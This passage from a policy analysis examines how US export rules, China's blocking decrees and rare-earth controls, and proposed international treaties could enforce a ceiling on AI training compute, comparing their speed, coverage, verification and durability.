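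A company could sue on the ground that BIS had exceeded its powers, but the same court has compared such claims to a "Hail Mary", a last attempt with little chance of success. Companies can also ask a court to review a penalty, and Seagate might have tested the FDPR that way if it had not settled. The warning about unilateral controls therefore serves mostly as advice to BIS. The Act also recognises international obligations as a reason for export controls. If the United States joined an agreement on training, BIS would have a clearer basis for enforcing that agreement abroad than it has for imposing a training limit unilaterally.

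### Consent after the fact

A rule is legitimate to the people it binds if they have reasons to accept it apart from fear of punishment. Legitimacy has practical consequences even when no court can strike the rule down. As Teter points out, the United States could struggle to punish a foreign company that already has its American machines and owns nothing within US reach. The United States would need help from the company's own government, which is more likely to cooperate if it regards the rule as legitimate.

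One argument for the FDPR is that foreign factories agreed to American conditions when they bought American equipment. That argument applies only to conditions that existed at the time of purchase. A factory that bought an etching machine in 2018 could not have agreed to restrictions that BIS wrote in 2020, and the new restrictions reduce the value of a machine it has already paid for. Congress exempted these rules from the usual requirement to invite public comment first, so BIS could put the November 2026 rule into force and take comments afterwards.

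The Dutch and Japanese controls have a better claim to be based on consent, because each government adopted its own controls and can repeal them. Singapore began negotiating only after BIS had released its rule, so it may still get better terms, but it did not help decide whether there should be a rule.

### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

Other governments can also judge an export rule by whether the United States applies it consistently and for its stated purpose. The clearest recent test is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, now suspended, which covered companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS wanted to stop listed companies from obtaining goods through firms they owned.

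The ownership test suited that purpose poorly. Teter describes a company owned half by British investors and half by fifty listed companies with 1% each. The rule would cover it, although no listed company controls it. The rule would not cover a company in which one listed firm held 49% and thousands of small shareholders held the rest, even though that firm could have real control.

Teter describes the first suspension, about six weeks after BIS published the rule, as part of a deal in which China agreed to halt export restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Under a BIS notice in the Federal Register (2025), the rule was to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The BIS notice does not mention China. But the same day, China suspended its own export controls on 16 American organisations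 for another two months, and said this followed from trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates make a bargain very likely, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the American extension as part of the truce.

The 2025 deal is weaker evidence of bad faith than Teter thinks. Teter argues that a government would not trade away a rule it thought necessary for security, but governments often give up one security measure to get another, as they do in arms control, and armed forces need rare earths for missiles and aircraft. The deal may have made the United States safer overall. It also left the existing Entity List and the controls on AI chips in place.

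The deal shows that the United States will suspend an export restriction for reasons unrelated to the conduct of the companies it covers. That would be a serious weakness in a training limit, because a country that had capped its own developers would want to know that its rivals would face the same cap next year. The latest suspension lasts about 62 days, shorter than a 90-day training run.

### Payment for permission to sell

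The revenue-sharing deals are harder to explain as security policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from shipping its H20 chip to China. It reversed the ban after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, responded that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips".

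Negotiations over the more powerful H200 went similarly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in December 2026 that President Trump had first asked for 50% of the proceeds, that Huang had suggested 15%, and that they had settled on 25%. His account comes from an official transcript, so it is better evidence than most reports about these negotiations. Asked about Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, Huang said the company would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same share.

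By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies, according to files released by a House committee. The chips may not have arrived, but if they all did, they could complete about 18 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each in 90 days. Together they would have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips ever smuggled into China.

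There may be a security case for these sales, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. The January 2026 rule also requires laboratory tests and customer screening. But the payment doesn't strengthen that case, because a chip is just as useful to a military after Nvidia gives up a quarter of the price. When the government earns money from each licence it grants, other countries have reason to doubt that it decides on security alone.

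The payments may have been unlawful too. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter (not the author of *Out of Control*), considered the H20 arrangement illegal (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026). Meeks himself said the administration was "trying to do something illegal" (Palmer, *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*, 2026).

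The anonymous newsletter The Intellectualist (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* that, in Meeks's account, the administration then devised a 25% tariff for the H200. That would fit the January 2026 rule, which requires China-bound chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States, where the government can tax them as imports. Meeks also said the general counsel knew of no checks by Nvidia on H200s after they reached China. These claims come from an opposition politician's summary of a closed-door interview, so they need more support than Huang's own testimony does.

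### A safety limit that leaves American companies free

Under current export rules, the United States restricts other countries' access to computing power without limiting its own. The November 2026 rule even exempts qualifying American companies from its new country-based licence requirements. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. This approach is consistent with the aim of keeping an advantage over China, but it would be hard to justify if the aim were to make AI safer.

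Suppose BIS used the FDPR to stop anyone abroad from training a model with more than 10^26 operations, while American companies continued to train with 10^27. BIS would struggle to justify the rule by saying that models above the threshold are dangerous whoever trains them, for example because developers might lose control of them. By that reasoning, the larger American runs would be a greater danger to Americans, and the government would still be allowing them. The protective ground would also fit badly, because it concerns conduct directed against a state's security, and an Indonesian company that trains a risky model for its own customers has not directed anything against the United States.

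BIS could instead argue that such models are dangerous in the wrong hands. That argument is more likely to meet the security tests, at least when the user is a hostile military. But the rule would then be a way of denying technology to rivals, and a country it targeted would have no reason to accept it as a shared safety limit. BIS would also find it hard to explain why the limit applied to Germany or Japan.

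The United States could defend the unequal treatment by arguing that it can supervise American developers but not foreign ones, so a large run in Texas may carry less risk than an identical one abroad. This would be a good argument if the government supervised those runs. The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 was a modest start, but it is no longer in force.

Article XX of GATT lets a country restrict exports to conserve a scarce natural resource only if it also restricts its own production or consumption. The security exception has no such condition, so a WTO panel might accept a training limit that applied only to foreign developers if the threat was plausible. Other governments could still ask why they should accept a burden that the United States had refused. Congress, though not BIS, could answer them by setting the same ceiling for American developers and requiring the same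 inspections.

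## Can other states block, copy or outgrow the rule?

A government that considers the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) unlawful can respond without a court ruling. It can forbid companies to obey the rule, write a similar rule for goods it controls, or build up suppliers that need no American technology. China has done some of each, and its progress with new suppliers matters most for a limit on training compute.

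### Laws that forbid compliance

Britain used a blocking law during the 1982 pipeline dispute, and in 1996 the European Union adopted its Blocking Statute to counter US sanctions. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* describes the European law as largely defensive.

A blocking law penalises a company for obeying the United States but does not remove the American penalty for disobeying. In 1982, Dresser's French subsidiary obeyed France and lost its American supplies. A blocking law changes a company's behaviour only if the company fears the new penalty more than the American one, which is unlikely for a chipmaker that depends on American machines.

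China has two sets of blocking rules. The Ministry of Commerce issued the first in 2021, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the second, Decree No. 835, on 13 April 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), finds that the decree mostly organises and expands powers China had developed since 2020.

Under the decree, the Ministry of Justice leads an inquiry into a foreign measure. It considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies. It can also consider "other factors", which gives officials wide discretion. The FDPR would be an obvious candidate for an inquiry, since it covers sales with no American party. Once the ministry announces that a measure is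 improper, no organisation or individual may carry it out or help others do so.

A company with business in China could face severe penalties. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, the government can put foreign companies that take part in such a measure on a Malicious Entity List. It can then freeze their property in China, stop their trade and investment there, fine them and deport their staff. It can do the same to companies they control. The Ministry of Justice can also order a particular organisation not to comply with the foreign measure, and Chinese companies can sue anyone whose compliance harmed them.

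A Chinese citizen or organisation that cannot avoid complying with the foreign measure can apply for an exemption. In *State Council Decree 835*, the law firm CMS found no public example of how the ministry would decide such an application.

### How China has used its blocking rules

China first used both sets of rules in May 2026, and neither case concerned chips. On 2 May the Ministry of Commerce forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. It acted under the 2021 rules, which bind people and companies in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. This was the first such order under those rules, according to the law firm Debevoise in *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

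The Ministry of Justice used Decree No. 835 within about a month. On 15 May it declared that parts of a European Union investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment, were improper. On 19 August it did the same for an investigation into the online retailer JD.com. The European Commission was examining foreign subsidies in both cases and had asked for information held in China. According to CMS, the ministry aimed in August to limit the information leaving China and did not dispute the European Union's right to review JD.com's case.

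CMS found that by then China had not publicly put any company on the Malicious Entity List or issued any prohibition order under the decree. In an advisory of 30 November, the US government still counted only the two European cases, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026).

China has blocked sanctions and requests for information, but not the chip controls. After BIS released the November 2026 rule, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The spokesperson promised necessary steps but didn't name any.

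One explanation is that blocking works best when the thing in dispute is already inside the country. China can stop a bank in Shanghai from handing over records, but it cannot make TSMC deliver a processor from Taiwan, even by punishing the company. Freezing the Chinese assets of every foreign supplier that obeyed the FDPR would also hurt companies that still sell China less advanced chips and machines.

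The wording of Decree No. 835 may also make it hard to use against the FDPR. In Geopolitechs' translation, Article 19 gives precedence to other laws on export control and to existing rules on foreign interference in China's trade with third countries. A Taiwanese company's refusal to sell to a Chinese customer seems to count as such interference, so the older blocking rules might apply instead. An order under those rules would bind a foreign supplier's subsidiary in China more clearly than its parent abroad.

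### A company under two laws

Suppose a German cloud company rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a Chinese AI developer and also has a large subsidiary in Shanghai. The rented chips exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so the company needs a US licence to continue after 17 February 2027, and BIS refuses to grant one.

If the company keeps serving its customer, it breaks US law and may be unable to buy its next generation of chips. If it ends the contract, it currently faces no penalty under Decree No. 835, because the Ministry of Justice has not declared the American rule improper. But the ministry could do so at any time. The customer could then sue in a Chinese court, and officials could freeze the company's property in Shanghai. The Shanghai subsidiary might qualify to apply for an exemption, but the decree has no exemption for its German parent.

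The company would probably obey the United States, because it has no good substitute for Nvidia's chips and most of its business is outside China. A company that earned most of its revenue in China and could run its service on Chinese chips might make the opposite choice. It could also try to avoid the conflict by selling the subsidiary, or by letting the contract expire and giving a commercial reason.

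The two governments' demands could also conflict before anyone refused a sale. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Stan's *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (2026) reports a warning in the US advisory that China could use Decree No. 834, a companion decree on supply-chain security, to punish companies for due diligence and audits. The agencies behind the advisory had an interest in presenting the decrees as dangerous. China's commerce ministry replied that the measures were defensive and that law-abiding companies had nothing to worry about, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

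China's actions in August 2026 give the warning some support. The commerce ministry put six American organisations on a countermeasure list for assisting US sanctions related to Xinjiang, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). One was the Responsible Business Alliance, whose audits many multinational companies use to check their Chinese suppliers. People and organisations in China may no longer work with it, according to Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China's Countermeasure List* (2026). On the same day, another Chinese agency suspended the follow-up factory inspections that American certification bodies had been doing for their Chinese counterparts.

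China took these steps, and tightened controls on drone exports, in response to American restrictions on telecommunications equipment and other products, not the chip controls. They still matter for a training limit because inspectors would need records and site visits, and China has recently penalised private organisations for providing similar evidence to a foreign government. American auditors checking a data centre in China for BIS would need China's consent, as would any Chinese company that gave them its records.

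### China's version of the rule

In October 2025 China wrote its own extraterritorial rule. It had required licences to export seven rare earths since April. The October rules added more elements and, for the first time, covered products that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to the blog Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, so foreign manufacturers would have found Chinese material about as hard to avoid as chip factories find American machines.

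China's rules closely resemble the American ones, so American officials would have had trouble objecting to the principle. Under both, a company whose only connection to the country is a material or machine it uses may need that country's permission to sell to a customer in a third country. A Japanese company using Chinese rare earths in its magnets could have come under Chinese law, just as a Taiwanese chip factory using an American inspection machine comes under US law.

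China suspended the October rules in November 2025, before anyone could see how well it would enforce them. Debevoise's *U.S.-China Tensions* (2026) says China did this in exchange for the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule. China later extended its suspension until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the American suspension ends the same day.

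Unlike the October rules, other Chinese controls are in force. In June 2026 the ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including defence companies and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ban also applies to people and organisations "from any country or region" that would pass these goods on from China, so a Korean distributor, for example, may not resell a controlled Chinese component to any of the ten. The ban doesn't reach as far as the FDPR because it covers only goods that originate in China.

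China has also proposed controls on AI itself. In October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The draft would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, and of some designs for AI chips and memory. It would also cover large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to keep AI under human control.

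China was therefore proposing to control large models a month before the United States removed its own unused classification code for model weights. The Chinese draft is based on parameter count and the American code was based on training operations, so the two can classify the same model differently. Training is commonly approximated as taking six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would pass 10^26 operations after about 8 trillion tokens. A model half that size could train on 17 trillion tokens, using just as much computation, and stay below the Chinese parameter threshold.

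| Chinese measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 rare-earth controls | Exports of seven rare earths without a licence | In force |
| October 2025 rare-earth rules | More rare earths, processing technology, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
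| Ban on dual-use goods for military users | Exports to the US military or for military use | In force |
| June 2026 listing | Chinese dual-use goods for ten American organisations, whoever supplies them | In force |
| October 2026 draft | Large AI models, some AI chip designs and other technologies | Proposed |

### Two states with a hold on each other

American companies make much of the equipment in chip factories, and China produces metals the industry needs, such as gallium and germanium. Each government can therefore stop work in factories it does not own, including some in the other's territory.

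China and the United States have each been careful with their strongest measures. On 24 November 2026, eight days after BIS released its rule on data centres, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire four days later. American chip controls still allow some sales to China, such as sales of the H200.

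This restraint would make a training limit harder to enforce against China. Suppose the United States found that a Chinese developer had exceeded a ceiling of 10^27 operations, and cut the developer's suppliers off from American technology. China could end its suspensions within days, and American manufacturers of cars, aircraft and weapons would bear some of the losses. An American president might therefore decide not to enforce the limit over a single training run.

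Indonesia or Brazil could retaliate much less than China could. The United States can therefore enforce the FDPR most easily against countries that are unlikely to train the largest models, and would struggle most with China, whose compliance American officials would most want to check.

Each country is also trying to keep the other dependent on it. The United States restricts China's access to the machines it would need to make advanced chips, and China's June listing cut off two companies that could help the United States do without Chinese rare earths. According to the US advisory, Decree No. 834 could also penalise foreign companies for moving away from a single Chinese supplier.

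### Supply without American technology

An AI chip falls outside the FDPR's legal scope only if its maker uses none of the listed American technology, software or machines. A Chinese factory that replaced 99 of its 100 American machines would still make chips subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

The United States can lose its leverage much sooner, once a factory on the Entity List can keep its existing machines running without American suppliers. BIS would also struggle to prove which machines the factory used.

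The customer may be easier to influence than the factory. Suppose a Malaysian cloud provider wanted to buy Huawei processors from a Chinese factory that still had one listed American machine. The sale could break US law, and the provider might hesitate if it also wanted Nvidia chips and feared losing access to them. Inside China, this threat works only on companies that still hope to buy American chips. Abroad, it would disappear if Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough that providers needed no others.

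China has not reached that point. Even Huawei's 6% share of the world's AI chips in 2025 overstates what China could make alone, because some of Huawei's processors contained dies made by TSMC.

China's chip production is most exposed to foreign pressure in lithography, other steps that need specialised factory equipment, and high-bandwidth memory. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, a Chinese factory has to print small features with older equipment. Replacing one foreign supplier does not remove the need for the others. If China had enough lithography machines but enough memory for only 100,000 processors, it could finish only 100,000. The United States could therefore keep some leverage for years after China had mastered most of the process. Most of that leverage would depend on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their companies make many of the products that are hardest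 to replace.

Chip design is less of an obstacle. Huawei was already designing its own chips when the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Another of the 2026 decrees, No. 842, lets Chinese companies challenge the legal protection of foreign chip designs and, in a national emergency, lets the state license a protected design without its owner's consent. Such a licence could let a Chinese factory legally copy a circuit, but the factory would still need the machines to make it.

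Companies outside China have less reason than Chinese companies to remove American technology from their production. A Taiwanese foundry would have to replace every listed machine to escape the FDPR, and would risk losing its American customers to gain sales to China. Huawei has already lost access to TSMC, so each replacement is worth the effort.

### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Huawei's case supports the argument that the controls sped up Chinese production, because the company developed a separate manufacturing chain only after US rules had cut it off from TSMC. Chinese cloud companies' recent move from Nvidia chips to domestic ones also supports it, as does the Soviet Union's decision in 1982 to build its own turbines.

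On the other reading, China would have tried to replace American technology anyway. Huawei's chip design business supports this, because the company built it while TSMC was still available. China's 2026 decrees and proposed controls on chip designs are weaker evidence. They show that the government wants its own supply chain, but they followed years of American restrictions, so they cannot show what it would have wanted without them.

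The two readings seem to fit different parts of the industry. The controls probably did little to make Huawei independent in chip design, because it already was. They affected manufacturing more, because Huawei had to find another factory. They also gave Chinese chipmakers customers. The high prices of smuggled Nvidia chips suggest that many Chinese companies would still choose American chips if they could buy them freely.

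Faster substitution does not necessarily mean the controls have failed, because Chinese developers have had less computing power in the meantime. American officials have to weigh that delay against the leverage they lose. Relaxing the controls might not restore that leverage, since a company that has lost its supplier once has good reason to keep a second one. Selling H200s may slow the move to Chinese chips, but it gives Chinese developers more computing power now.

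### How much independent supply would defeat a limit

A country can break a training limit with enough chips for one run, without matching TSMC's output. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes 32,500 H100-equivalents, and a run of 10^27 takes 325,000. The world had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026 and 312 million by the end of 2028.

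The table shows the share of the world's computing power that a single training run would need under a fixed ceiling and at a moving frontier. The last column assumes that the largest run takes 10^27 operations in 2026 and grows fivefold each year, as frontier runs have recently done.

| End of year | Run of 10^26 | Run of 10^27 | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2027 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
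| 2028 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

A fixed ceiling becomes easier to exceed each year, even if the country outside the controls keeps only a small and constant share of world production. By the end of 2026, a supply chain with less than a thousandth of the world's computing power could support a training run of 10^26 operations. China almost certainly has more than that from its own chips alone, although not all of it is in large clusters. The FDPR therefore cannot keep Chinese developers below a ceiling that low.

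For the next few years, a restriction on advanced machines and memory could keep Chinese developers away from the frontier for longer by holding back their largest training runs, while doing little about smaller ones. If the largest runs keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips, a country relying on its own production will need a rising share of that supply to keep up. That growth cannot continue indefinitely, because within about six years of the end of 2028 a single run would need all the chips in the world.

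Officials who wanted to use this leverage for a training limit would therefore have to decide how high to set the ceiling and how soon to act. A low ceiling already depends on China's consent, while American pressure could help support a high one for some years. But each use of that pressure gives Chinese companies another reason to replace their remaining American machines. Chips from a factory that had replaced them all would fall outside the FDPR, and the United States would need another way to count them.

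## What would a treaty do that one country's law cannot?

US export law does not cover an AI chip that a Chinese factory makes without American technology, but an inspector in a data centre could still count it. The inspector would need the Chinese government's consent, which it could give in advance by joining a treaty. A treaty can also limit training in the United States, which export rules do not restrict. However, a treaty needs the agreement of the governments it restrains, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue export rules without it.

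### A draft treaty to delay superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

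Under the draft treaty, member countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would be free of controls. Developers could keep using existing models but could add no more than 10^23 operations of training. Inspectors would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever was higher, so a developer could not lower its total by changing the precision.

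This ceiling is very low. Training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 21 times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and training GPT-6 Astra took nearly a thousand times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods will make a model trained at the ceiling more capable each year.

The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, in one place or closely linked, to be in a facility that the country had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this requirement would affect few hobbyists. BIS's November 2026 rule has a threshold about 47 times higher and applies only to certain customers, while the draft would apply to every owner in every member country. The same threshold would apply to Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, and to data centres in Texas and Shanghai.

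Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule allowed for lost and damaged chips without this safeguard. Large data centres could stay in place under their existing owners, but some owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

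### Who would decide, and who could refuse

An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections.

Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to give the technical body supervised access to the code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A French university that wanted to train a model using 5×10^23 operations would therefore need permission from two foreign governments. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either council member could veto any exception.

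Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. The council could order a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Gansu. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

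Scher and colleagues' proposal partly makes up for this veto by having the United States and China run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. That would help either country detect a secret site, but it would not get inspectors into the site.

Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, except in unusual cases. They would also need the technical body's authorisation to buy other fairly advanced chips, including the processors in most phones and laptops. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so China would gain lawful access to American chips in return for accepting inspections. It might still not get ASML's best machines, because the whole council, including the United States, would have to consent to sales of chipmaking equipment.

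### Breach and withdrawal under the draft

The council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, requiring a country to give up hardware or calling for sanctions. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. A member could take such action against any country as a last resort, and the council would review it afterwards.

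For countries that had not joined, this would claim far more authority than the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) does, since a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that accept it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many states reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent. Striking a training run would be especially hard to justify as self-defence, because the harm would depend on what the model later did.

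A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove its large AI clusters and chipmaking machines from its territory or permanently disable them, under supervision. A government that wanted to leave to train larger models would be very unlikely to give up the hardware it needed. In that case, the only real obstacle would be the threat of sanctions or force.

### The ban on research

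Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would need 2.7×10^25 today, more than GPT-4 took. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or undermine the inspections.

The draft treaty's restrictions on AI research are probably its hardest part to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments would be easier to detect, and researchers often need them to learn whether an idea still works at scale.

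Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants and sting operations. A ban might reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but Scher calls that figure speculative. If a treaty did not restrict research, it would have to lower its threshold from 16 H100s to less than one to offset three years of threefold annual progress.

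### A global compute regime

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop training above a chosen ceiling. National laws would place most of the duties on companies. Chipmakers would report what they produced and sold, their suppliers would report transfers of critical machines and parts, and cloud providers would check their customers.

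The proposal does not specify a ceiling on training compute. A panel of experts would lower the ceiling when a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation. Governments would also set yearly quotas for chip production, much as US drug regulators do for controlled substances. The proposal's examples of such governments include the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. Unless China joined, Huawei could expand production while quotas limited its foreign competitors.

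An international body would keep a register of chips and inspect factories, while accredited auditors checked data centres. The body might have no formal power over governments, but a company that broke the rules could lose its licence, its access to critical components or its software updates, and governments could coordinate sanctions. Later chips might also enforce the ceiling on computation through an allowance that has to be renewed.

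These penalties are much like the ones BIS already uses. The main difference is that several governments would write the rules together. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations, with national agencies issuing licences as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so a regime based in either one would still be a restriction that other countries imposed on China. A UN regime could include China but would probably take longer to negotiate.

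### A menu for inspectors

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check where AI chips are, whether known chips are doing a large training run, and whether the model a developer submits for testing is the one it actually uses. The report is not binding and prescribes no penalties. Al Ramiah and colleagues take most of their mechanisms from it, and Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so agreement among the three proposals is not independent support for any of them.

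Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and install security cameras now, while most technical methods need years of research. A treaty is valuable largely because it can provide this access.

One way to check compliance is to account for how the chips' time was used. A data centre with 50,000 H100s provides 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision needs at least 28 million of them. If inspectors can establish that permitted work took up at least 74% of the time, too little remains for such a run. For a ceiling of 10^24 operations, they would have to account for more than 99.7% of it. A small error in the records could then hide a violation, so a treaty with a lower ceiling needs much better inspections.

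Scher and Thiergart also see a use for export controls, because fewer governments have to join for a treaty to work if most AI chips are in a few countries. They suggest that a large enough American lead could make a treaty unnecessary for a while, since the United States could control frontier development through its own laws. This looks less likely now that Chinese developers have large numbers of smuggled, rented and domestic chips.

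### What arms control suggests

Nuclear treaties have usually taken years to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969 and signed their first agreement in 1972. They negotiated the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) intermittently for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it entered into force three years later.

Negotiators can agree much faster when they leave out the hardest problem. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks on a complete ban. The treaty allowed underground tests, which were difficult to detect. An AI treaty could similarly start with clusters of 100,000 chips and leave smaller ones until later.

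The closest precedent for a ceiling on training is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they would respect the cap, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. The United States wanted better ways to measure Soviet explosions, because seismic estimates could be off by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's best estimates of training compute are even less precise. Governments that agreed on a ceiling of 10^26 operations could face the same delay while they worked out how to measure the compute used in a training run.

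Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of certain factories for 13 years, weighing large vehicles as they left and sometimes x-raying them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Watching the gate would be less useful at a data centre, because a trained model can be sent out over a network. Inspectors would need to see what happened inside, as they do at nuclear plants.

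A right to inspect is also less useful if governments are reluctant to invoke it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. The record doesn't show whether the threat of inspection deterred violations or governments found the accusation too damaging to make.

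A treaty can restrain most countries for decades even if it fails to stop a few determined ones. For example, 191 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Major powers have also left arms treaties they no longer wanted. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the INF Treaty in 2019, each time after six months' notice.

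### The two approaches compared

The table compares current US export rules with a hypothetical treaty that both the United States and China have joined. Where the answer depends on the treaty's terms, the table uses the MIRI draft.

| Criterion | US export rules | Treaty | Which does better, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release | Usually several years | The rules, because BIS needs no other government's agreement |
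| Coverage of the United States and China | Many Chinese purchases and rentals, but no training at home by American companies and no chips made without American technology | All large clusters in both countries | The treaty, because it limits both countries' developers |
| Access to sites | Only if the host government allows it | Continuous at declared sites, but subject to a veto at suspected secret ones | The treaty, because members consent in advance |
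| Durability | BIS can suspend a rule at any time, and Chinese suppliers are reducing its leverage | Unlimited in time, but better training methods weaken a fixed ceiling | The treaty, because it does not depend on American technology |
| Cost to third states | Licences and lost customers, but no limit on the size of training runs | A low ceiling, inspections and no vote on the council | The rules, unless a treaty has a higher ceiling or gives other states a vote |
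| Ease of exit | The United States can stop overnight, while foreign companies must give up American technology | 12 months' notice, compared with three to six months in several older treaties | The treaty, because other countries get a warning |
| Response to breach | BIS can quickly cut off a company | The council has to agree on joint measures, though members can act alone in an emergency | The rules against companies that need American supplies; neither has a safe way to punish the United States or China |

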